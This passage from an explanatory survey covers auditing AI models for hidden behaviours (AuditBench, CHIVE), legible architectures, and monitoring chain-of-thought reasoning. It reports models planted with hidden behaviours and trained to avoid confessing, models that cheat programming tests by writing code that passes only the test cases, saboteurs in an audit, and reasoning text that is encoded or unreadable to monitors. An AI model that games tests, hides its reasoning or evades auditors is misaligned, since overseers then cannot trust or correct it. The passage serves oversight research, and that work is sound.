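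The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. It wrote up to about 25,000 tokens while investigating, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten to be right. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so the success rates are higher than they would be if the agent could make only one guess.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set, for a total of 11,648 audits. At two hours per audit, one person would need more than eleven years of full-time work to do them all.

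With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue pieces of ordinary text outside the chat format, using a wide variety of openings written by a second AI model. The technique didn't help when the agent had to write the openings itself.

Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped only with the easiest group of models:

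| Planting method | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | examples of evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | examples of evasive answers | about 0 |
| Documents | evasive answers, with confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | evasive answers, with confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, without involving the agent. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the audits, a mismatch they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. One cause was that the agent left tools unused. It never used the basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent. One meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the success rate with it was only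 22.3%.

The agent also missed the meaning of evidence it had seen. One group of models cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A programmer might have thought of test cases straight away. AuditBench had no human auditors, so we don't know which of these tools would have helped a person.

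### CHIVE and behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, an automated system that investigates behaviours nobody planted. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and an AI model picks out responses that seem unexpected. An agent then tries different edits to the prompt to find the cause, and a judge decides how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs $1 to $2 in fees for the AI investigator.

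The random-number function that Gemma got wrong is one of its cases. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent found that parameter names suggesting a range, such as "max" and "min" or "upper" and "lower", triggered the mistake. Neutral names such as "a" and "b" or "multiplier" and "offset" mostly prevented it.

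Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test interpretability tools. A second agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 points. The researchers left out edits whose measured effect was between 15 and 50 points. Some predictors could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

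None of the tools helped the predictor, which the researchers scored by how often it gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that did not. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, each tool changed this score by about one percentage point or less, whatever the settings. Results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better instructions and settings also failed.

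The predictors used the tools and changed their answers as a result, but the improvements and new mistakes cancelled out. Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools list concepts without showing how they are connected. For example, a tool might report parameter names and a number range without indicating that one led to the other. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly linked the cause to the effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

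This may also explain why the same kinds of tools did well in earlier auditing games, where an auditor could look for the traces that narrow training leaves. In natural cases, something ordinary in the prompt usually causes the behavior.

Some researchers argue that these tools are more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour, and the models' first three guesses included the same cause in at least 60% of attempts.

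The predictors could not edit the prompt or alter the model's internal activity, because that would have meant running the experiment whose outcome they had to predict. Karvonen and colleagues do not know how well a perfect predictor could do under this rule, and tools that trace circuits might succeed where these three failed. The researchers also selected behaviours with fairly clear causes in the prompt, though the tools were no more useful without this selection. The predictors were AI models, so people might have got more, or less, from the tools' output.

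### Agents with a deadline

In September 2026, researchers had twelve AI models investigate the records of a message board that AI agents had set up on a German wiki. Each model had 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to write a report, time limits like those a human auditor might face. An AI judge compared the reports with one by human investigators. Most of the score depended on how many of the human investigators' findings a report contained.

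GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% after 10 minutes, 39% after 30 minutes and 49% after two hours. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 51.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored lower with two hours than with 30 minutes, and part of its difficulty was in selecting what to report. When the researchers allowed longer reports, Astra's coverage of the human findings rose by six percentage points, more than any other model's.

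These scores measure how agents' results change with time, but not how agents compare with people working to the same deadline. The human report served as the answer key, so an agent could not get credit for a true finding that the human investigators had missed. The agents were also explaining a series of events from records, which is a different task from explaining why one model behaves as it does.

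### What an agent's success implies about people

When an agent finds the right cause, the evidence it needed must have been available through its tools or its own knowledge. To find the cause too, a person would have to collect that evidence in a reasonable time and understand what it meant.

The agent's token count doesn't show how long a person would need for the audit. AuditBench's limit of 25,000 tokens is roughly 19,000 words, which a person could read in about 80 minutes but would need about eight hours to type. Neither figure is an estimate of the audit time, and the limit also excludes the text that the tools returned.

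In CHIVE, an investigation typically involves 10 to 15 experiments with 30 responses each. At one minute per response, a person would need five to seven and a half hours just to read them, while an agent can do the whole audit for about $2. A good programmer might guess the cause of Gemma's mistake from one response and test the guess with a single edit, but another auditor might never think of parameter names. Researchers would have to time people to find out which is more typical.

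A machine can also understand a model that a person can't. Chiaburu and colleagues asked people and an AI system to explain two features of an image model and then predict how active each feature would be on other images. The AI system did better overall. Most people correctly identified the concepts as "branches" and "water" but found it much harder to predict the activity. The AI auditors translated the Breakout network's weights back into code, but this doesn't show that a person could have read those weights.

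An agent may also use prior knowledge to name the right cause without learning much from the model it is auditing. It may have read about a planted behaviour during its own training, or know from experience with similar models which mistakes are common. Researchers can check for this by giving the agent only a description of the behaviour, as Karvonen and colleagues did. If it still finds the cause, its success is not evidence that the model's internal workings are easy to understand.

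Repeating an audit many times with the same agent doesn't make the results more representative of people. Sixteen runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 give a good estimate of how often that agent succeeds, but it may miss the same clue every time, while people would differ in training and experience. Researchers could use several AI models as auditors, though these may still all miss things that people would notice.

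An agent's failure is equally hard to interpret, because an agent that fails an audit on its own may still help a person carry one out. The agent in Treutlein and colleagues' test was useful for searching, even though its own report missed two of the three saboteurs. A developer who wants to know whether an audit will succeed should therefore test the person and the agent together.

Agents could still be useful for comparing tools or models, even if their success rates differ from people's. If the same models are hard for both people and agents to explain, researchers could use agents for most of the comparisons. There is evidence for trusting the image-unit formula in this way, because it correctly predicted new people's results on new units. AuditBench and CHIVE have not been tested this way.

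Researchers can also test whether people understand an explanation that an agent has found. Barez and colleagues propose a measure of how much explanations help people repair a model:

debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

If people fix 30% of errors on their own and 55% with the agent's explanations, the debugging utility is 25 percentage points. In that case, people understand the explanations well enough to use them, even if they could not have found the causes themselves.

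## Are some architectures easier to explain than others?

Automated auditors could make audits cheaper, but developers could also try to build models that are easier to explain. Architecture clearly matters for very small models. For example, participants in a study by Slack and colleagues could work through a small decision tree more reliably than a small neural network. Language models are too large for that kind of test, so designers of more legible ones have mostly measured other properties, such as how many units have an obvious meaning or how many connections a circuit contains.

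Researchers who design a model to be easier to explain also have to show that it still works well. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that anyone could replace a neural network with a linear regression, which would be easy to interpret but would probably perform very badly.

### Making units compete

Elhage and colleagues changed one step in a transformer's MLPs. Normally, each unit applies a simple rule to its own total and ignores the other units. In the new design, the units in a layer compete:

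SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the units' totals, and softmax converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, most of which go to the largest numbers. The effect is easiest to see with four units:

| Totals before | Activity after (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

A concept that strongly activates one unit passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread evenly over four units shrinks to a quarter of its size. It is therefore advantageous to represent each important concept with its own unit.

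On its own, this change made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activity to a standard size. With this step, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones of the same size, at sizes up to 50 billion learned values.

The test of legibility used human judges, though they were some of the paper's own authors. They judged 660 units without knowing which model each came from. For each unit, they looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated it and had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activity. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found a rule for about 60% of units with the new design and 35% with the ordinary one.

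In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. Elhage and colleagues suggest that units in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. But they judged only 60 units from each version. The nine-point difference therefore has a margin of error of about 17 points, which means the largest model could have benefited as much as the smaller ones or not at all.

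A unit counted as interpretable if the evaluator had a plausible theory about it. There was no answer key, and nobody checked whether the theories were correct. Standards also varied between evaluators. One accepted only about 20% of the ordinary units, while the other two each accepted about 40%, although all three accepted about 60% of the units with the new design.

The normalisation step raises a more serious problem. If a layer contains only a weak, spread-out pattern, such as the quarters in the table, normalisation enlarges it again and later layers can use it. Concepts spread over many units may therefore influence the output even though they are almost invisible in the units before normalisation, which is where the evaluators looked.

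To look for such hidden concepts, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when those words described parts of the body. After normalisation, many more of the weaker activations were unrelated to those words. This check was informal and the researcher knew which examples were which, but it suggests that the design makes some concepts easier to find and others harder. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about their measure, because a unit that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to others when less active.

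### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each MLP unit can read from and write to every number in the list the model keeps for a token. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. Each unit then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many units. The difference from a dense transformer is partly in architecture and partly in training, since the researchers decided how many connections to keep and training determined which ones.

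The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else was frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that were equally good at predicting code. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely hurt performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

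A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues also studied three of them by hand. One decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. A simple list such as [1, 2] needs one closing bracket at the end, and a list inside another list needs two. The circuit works in three steps:

1. Every opening bracket activates a bracket detector.
2. An attention head averages the detector's activity over all the tokens so far, and the model treats the result as the depth of nesting.
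3. A second attention head compares this average with a threshold and, if it is high enough, makes the model predict two closing brackets.

The weakness is in the second step, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. The following invented numbers, with a threshold of 0.15, show what should happen:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
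|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |

The full model made both kinds of mistake. Someone who had only seen it succeed on short lists might have concluded that it counted brackets and expected it to handle long lists too. The circuit therefore gave Gao and colleagues a causal account that passed a difficult counterfactual test. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they may use a similar method.

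Each of the three circuits took roughly a researcher-day, including the time spent removing parts that the program had wrongly kept and testing the explanation by intervening on the network. Gao and colleagues chose these circuits because they looked simple, and they had also built the models, so other auditors might need longer with other circuits. The researchers also started from a clearly defined task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. An auditor investigating an unexplained behaviour might not know which examples to use.

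They did not time anyone explaining the same behaviour in a dense model, so we don't know how much time the sparse design saves. Explaining the dense circuit would take about 16 days if the work grew in proportion to circuit size, but research on computer code gives little reason to expect it to, since a program's size is a poor guide to how long people need to understand it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a given total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability remains difficult.

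### Making existing models sparse

Developers might avoid some of this cost by using a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match an already trained dense model, along with "bridges" that translated each layer's activity between the two. They then changed the activity in the sparse model that recorded which quotation mark had opened the text. When they transferred this change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with the wrong mark. A similar experiment on another task, with a second sparse model matched to the same dense one, had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary, but they show that an explanation found in a sparse model can sometimes predict how to change a dense one.

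Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a separate model. A layer's weights form a large table, or matrix, and they approximate it by multiplying two others that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a path that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. Researchers can switch these paths off one at a time, as they would with units. In models with up to 27 billion learned values, circuits built from these paths needed fewer connections than circuits from competing methods to reach the same sufficiency and necessity scores.

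So far, Yan and colleagues have measured the size of the circuits and how closely the rewritten model matches the original, but not how well people understand either. If the rewriting also helps people, the same trained model could be hard to explain in one form and easier in another, so legibility will depend on how researchers describe a network as well as on its architecture.

### Explaining one weight at a time

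Circuits cover only the tasks that researchers choose to study. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could specify when a single weight matters, across all the text a model might see. They removed a weight, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe what those places had in common.

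To test a description, they put the weight back only where the description applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. Suppose it is normally 2.00, rises to 2.10 when the weight is removed, and falls to 2.02 when the weight is restored only in the places described. Recovery is the fraction of the rise that is undone, here 0.8. Restoring the weight everywhere except those places should undo very little of the rise. To pass, a description needed a recovery of at least 0.75 where it applied and at most 0.25 everywhere else. It also could not apply to more than half of the text, because a description that covered everything would get full recovery without explaining anything.

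| Nonzero weights with a description that passed | On the text used to write it | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison, because their architectures differ only in the limit on nonzero weights. The sparse model's advantage was less than twofold on the text used to write the descriptions, but more than sixfold on new text. Most of the apparent successes in the dense models were therefore descriptions that happened to fit one set of passages.

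Even in the best sparse model, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no description that passed reliably. No people judged the descriptions. Some were little more than lists of tokens, such as "200", "201" and "202". Such a list can correctly identify where a weight matters without telling a person what it does.

### Image classifiers that show their evidence

Some image models produce an explanation as part of reaching a decision. ProtoPNet, for example, learns *prototypes*, small patches of training photographs that are typical of a category. It compares a new picture with each patch, adds up the weighted similarities for each category and chooses the one with the highest total. In principle, the user can see that the model called a bird a particular species because its wing looked like a wing in a training photograph.

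Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether such explanations help people. (HIVE has no connection with CHIVE, the automated system that investigates unexpected behaviours.) Nearly 1,000 people took part in studies of four methods:

| Method | How it explains a decision |
|---|---|
| GradCAM | marks the important areas of a picture for an ordinary network |
| BagNet | adds up evidence from small areas and shows where it came from |
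| ProtoPNet | matches parts of the picture to learned prototypes |
| ProtoTree | asks a series of yes-or-no questions about prototypes |

Kim and colleagues hid the names of the categories and used bird species for much of the study, so that most participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the main task, participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation, and had to choose the correct one. Their accuracy was only 40%, which means about 20% of participants knew the answer, after allowing for lucky guesses.

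This tests whether people can notice the model's mistakes, not whether they know what caused its decision. An explanation could accurately show that a model had matched the wrong wing, and the match might still look convincing to someone who knew nothing about birds. But people's judgments of which image patches were similar also differed from those of the prototype models. That is a problem for a causal account, because "it chose this species because the wings look alike" will mislead anyone with a different idea of what looks alike.

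The complete explanations were also too complicated to show. ProtoPNet had 2,000 prototypes for 200 species, so Kim and colleagues left out most of the technical details. ProtoTree had 511 decision points, which people in pilot studies found overwhelming. In the final version, participants worked through only the last two decisions and saw the model's answers for the earlier ones. A model can therefore be designed to be interpretable and still be too large for anyone to follow in full.

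*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the ratings collected in HIVE were too fine-grained to be reliable, and that participants should have seen the similarity values that prototype models use to make decisions. Showing these values might have improved people's scores, but the experiments on apartment prices found that extra numbers can also make a model harder to predict.

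HIVE did not cover the *concept bottleneck*, another well-known design. This type of model first estimates named properties, such as a bird's wing colour, then chooses a species using only those estimates. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the learned concepts may not correspond to the properties they are named after. An auditor who reads "red wing" could therefore be wrong about what the model detected.

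Later researchers have adapted HIVE for newer designs. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a pilot in which 33 people used explanations from four methods for classifying birds. Each method received 99 responses per task, so differences of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### Models that reason in writing

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, might let people follow the model's reasons without examining its units. On hard problems, the model may need the text to keep track of intermediate steps, so the reasoning that leads to the answer should appear there, but on easy problems, it could work out the answer internally and write a justification afterwards.

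*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's chain of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales, legibility and coverage. Legibility here means only whether the user can follow the text, which must be in the language of the question, so it is narrower than the legibility of a model. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in the wrong language would score badly for legibility but could get full marks for coverage.

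A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored five models for legibility and coverage on difficult tests of science, mathematics and visual puzzles, using only the questions each model answered correctly. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results, but Google made both markers and two of the five models. Nobody measured whether people could follow the text as well as these scores suggest.

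The markers gave lower scores when Emmons and colleagues deliberately spoiled the text. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language reduced its legibility score to between 0 and 50%, and deleting important steps reduced its coverage score.

Coverage measures whether the written steps are enough to reach the answer. Emmons and colleagues say they are not measuring whether the model used those steps, so high scores don't show that the text is faithful. They also left out wrong answers, so that a confused model would not be mistaken for one that hid its reasoning. This is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes the mistakes that auditors are often trying to explain.

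There is also evidence that written reasoning can become hard or impossible for people to read. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese when the user had written in another language, and some of its reasoning left out most of the necessary calculations. GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave a solution that its reasoning never mentioned. Earlier researchers had found an odd writing style in real chains of thought, which Emmons and colleagues imitated as one way of spoiling text. Training can cause this kind of change, as it did when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers.

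Architecture could matter even more if developers adopt *latent reasoning*, as Emmons and colleagues warn they may. A model that reasons this way carries its intermediate steps forward as internal numbers instead of words. Auditors could not read those steps as text and would have to study them with the tools they use on the rest of the network.

### Are ordinary networks clearer than they look?

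Many of these designs assume that ordinary networks are hard to understand because they pack unrelated concepts into the same units. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has units. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share something that people had missed, but thought it more likely that the network had combined unrelated concepts.

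In October 2026, Cammarata argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the earlier view while at OpenAI. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape found in both. Cammarata thinks that a unit starts by detecting one thing and later comes to detect related things as well. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might think they were unrelated.

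In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90% of units have one main job, counting each unit's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable, by its most generous measure. Both the tools and the models have changed since then, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from each. Cammarata calls the essay that reports these estimates a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as a single job.

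The essay also contains one of the strongest claims that architecture matters. Cammarata found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. In a version with the same training data and model size, but with ordinary improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn, 99 to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. If this is right, developers may already have made networks easier to interpret without trying.

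The available test with people gives no sign of such a large improvement. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants did about as well on InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) as on eight other networks. But the test was not limited to units from the last layer, and it was easy enough that it could have missed a real difference. A blinded test of the last layer before and after Cammarata's changes would be more informative.

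### Strong activity, weak activity and what units do

Much of the disagreement is about whether weak activity matters. People often understand a unit's strongest responses but can't predict its weaker ones. If the weaker ones barely affect the output, auditors can safely ignore them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

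They also had AI agents write a description of each unit, which a separate AI judge used to predict whether the unit would become active in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain useful information, but random text is an easy comparison, and the test did not measure whether people could use the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some units have several unrelated functions.

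In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) support part of this view. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looks at what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in text about the author of the fourth Gospel and in text about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In both of these seemingly unrelated cases, the unit makes the name "John" more likely. An automatic description of when the unit is active did not mention the name.

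In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once. This figure is not directly comparable with Cammarata's 90%, because a unit could add different concepts in different contexts without ever adding two at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many units, though most of them represent something related to the fact. An auditor might therefore understand each unit easily but still have many to read.

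*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply published under the name inneratom-ai (2026), is mainly about the number of units. It measures how many units each of 23 open models had to keep active per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, a family of dense models, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more units.

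Reading the 286,000 units needed for a single token would take about 4,800 hours at one minute per unit, the fast end of Elhage and colleagues' test. An auditor who wants to explain one behaviour will need to read far fewer, because most of those units will be irrelevant to it. But the auditor first has to find the relevant ones and then work out how they affect one another. Elhage and colleagues warned in 2022 that a clear label for every unit would not by itself give people an overall picture of a large model.

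In their reply, the inneratom-ai researchers also question whether mixture-of-experts models have clearer units. In two such models, the experts' units looked selective partly because each expert received only certain kinds of token. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard statistical method instead, the units looked almost as selective. They have not yet repeated this check on the model Goodfire used, and they plan to test Cammarata's 90% figure in a separate labelling study.

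Other critics doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most advanced models. Hilton could be right even if most units have one main function, just as someone can know most of the words in a contract without understanding what it commits them to.

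A more practical test is whether clear units help with an audit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each unit in a fine-tuned model with the same unit in the original and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. The method needs a copy of the original model, which Hubinger's proposed auditing game would not allow. It may also benefit from the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind, which a naturally acquired behaviour would lack.

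## What experiment would show that an architecture is legible?

Clear units and small circuits are reasons to expect that people could explain a model, but neither shows that they can. Researchers can rank the evidence for calling an architecture legible by how much of an auditor's job it covers:

| Evidence, from weak to strong | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The model's parts look meaningful | Nobody may know what the parts do together |
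| Its circuits are small | A small circuit can be hard to find or understand |
| People predict its outputs | They may be right for the wrong reason |
| Auditors who don't know the answer reach correct causal accounts faster than with a rival architecture | The advantage may be limited to the behaviours and models tested |
| The advantage holds for behaviours the designers did not choose, and as models grow | Better tools or much larger models could change the result |

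The ranking builds on Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation, which range from experts doing real work to scores calculated without people.

A large project can still produce evidence of the kind at the top of the table. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that bases part of each prediction on named concepts from a library of more than 33,000. The paper reports that such models become more interpretable as they grow, because larger ones recognise the concepts more accurately and rely on them more. Neither measurement involves people. In a separate study, nine annotators read lists of words typical of 100 concepts and judged in 55% of their responses that the words formed a recognisable concept. This tests the concept library, but not whether people can explain what the model does.

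An architecture could also fail the weaker tests and pass the stronger ones, for instance if auditors could explain its behaviour by editing prompts, without reading its units. Measures that take little effort are therefore useful for choosing which architectures to test more thoroughly, but they can't replace the thorough test.

### What others have proposed

Barez and colleagues come closest to proposing the stronger kind of test. In their "identification task", people see a model's errors and look for the cause, with or without an explanation to help them, while researchers record their accuracy and time. They also recommend repeating the analysis with different random seeds and reporting every measure, including unfavourable ones. However, their protocol compares explanation methods rather than architectures.

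Anthropic's auditing game kept its teams blind to the answer, but it had only one model and four teams. Taylor and colleagues note that a team can play a blinded game only once, so their own game, with a single auditing team, could not provide detection rates. *Position* (2026) offers a checklist for explainability papers that covers whether the claims are falsifiable and whether people have tested the explanations in their intended setting. It acknowledges that perhaps no single paper meets every criterion, although earlier research has met each one separately.

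The design below is a new combination of these published parts, with two architectures in place of two tools.

### The comparison, step by step

1. Train the new architecture and an ordinary transformer on the same data, and match them on capability.
2. Repeat the training several times for each architecture, with different random starting values.
3. Ask people outside the design team to choose behaviours and plant the same ones in both architectures, at the same rate. Add natural behaviours, and leave some models with nothing planted.
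4. Give auditors equal training on both architectures, then assign models and behaviours to them at random.
5. Give every audit the same time limit and equally good tools.
6. Have graders mark the accounts without knowing which architecture they describe, and test the accounts on interventions that the auditors have not seen.
7. Publish the criterion for success before the first audit.

The models being compared should be equally capable, since a weaker model may be easier to explain simply because it does less. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. The gap can be small. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) found that keeping a small transformer's attention heads completely separate raised its loss by 8%, but the increase was only 2.5% when the heads had limited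 communication. Researchers can match an ordinary transformer to an interpretable model by shrinking the transformer or stopping its training early. Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with similar loss on their training data. Both models should also be equally good at the tasks the auditors will investigate.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well six image models performed and how well people understood their features. Matching architectures on performance might therefore be unnecessary. But with six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, so the study could have missed a substantial trade-off.

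Natural behaviours are harder to match across architectures than planted ones, because a behaviour may occur in only one of the two. Researchers could search both with an automated system such as CHIVE, keep the behaviours that occur at similar rates in both, and establish their causes by editing prompts. Colin and colleagues did something similar with features. They showed every model the same 559 images and chose the features that mattered most to each model's answers, instead of sampling features at random.

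*PatchLens* (2026), which tests a tool for teaching non-experts how language models work, randomly assigned each participant to one of two tools, so that nothing learned from one could help with the other. Skilled auditors are too scarce to divide this way, so each should work on both architectures, in random order and with different behaviours for each architecture.

For blind grading, the accounts need some editing, because any mention of sparse connections reveals the architecture. The wording of the questions can also favour one side. In one *PatchLens* question, all four answer options referred to the model's weights, a term that the rival tool used but the *PatchLens* lessons did not. A rubric that gives marks for naming a circuit would be similarly unfair if only one set of tools displayed circuits.

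After the auditor submits an account, researchers change the prompt or ablate parts of the model in ways the auditor has not seen, and someone else uses the account to predict the results. Researchers can make the same prompt changes for both architectures, but not the same ablations, because the parts differ. The main comparison should therefore use prompt changes, with ablations as a separate check on accounts that name internal parts.

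The criterion could be that auditors solve cases at a higher rate with the new architecture, that the 95% confidence interval excludes equal rates, and that they submit no more wrong accounts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, similarly requires developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

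*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that researchers should make stronger causal claims only when others can verify and repeat the work. It cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences replicate with new data. For a test of legibility, this means releasing the models, accounts and grades so that another team can regrade the accounts or audit the same models with new people.

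### How many audits it would take

The calculation uses the *solving rate*, which is the chance that an auditor who is still working will reach a correct account in the next hour. HR, short for hazard ratio, is the solving rate with the new architecture divided by the rate with its rival. A standard formula from medical trials gives the number of successful audits needed when the two architectures get equal numbers of audits:

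successful audits = 4(z_a + z_b)² ÷ (ln HR)²

Here z_a depends on the accepted risk of a false positive and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z_b depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and is 0.84 for 80%. To detect a doubling of the solving rate:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 65.3

The experiment therefore needs 66 successful audits, or about 530 researcher-hours if each takes eight hours. Smaller advantages are much more expensive to detect:

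| Ratio of solving rates | Successful audits needed | Researcher-hours at eight per success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 26 | about 210 |
| 2 | about 66 | about 530 |
| 1.5 | about 190 | about 1,500 |
| 1.25 | about 630 | about 5,000 |

These figures leave out failed audits. Suppose the time limit is 16 hours and half the audits of the ordinary transformer succeed. If the new architecture doubles the solving rate throughout, its unsolved share is a half squared, or a quarter, so three-quarters of its audits succeed. The average success rate across the two architectures is then 62.5%, and researchers need about 106 audits to get 66 successes. The 40 failures take 16 hours each, which adds 640 hours and brings the total to about 1,170, roughly ten times the researcher-hours that Anthropic's four teams recorded.

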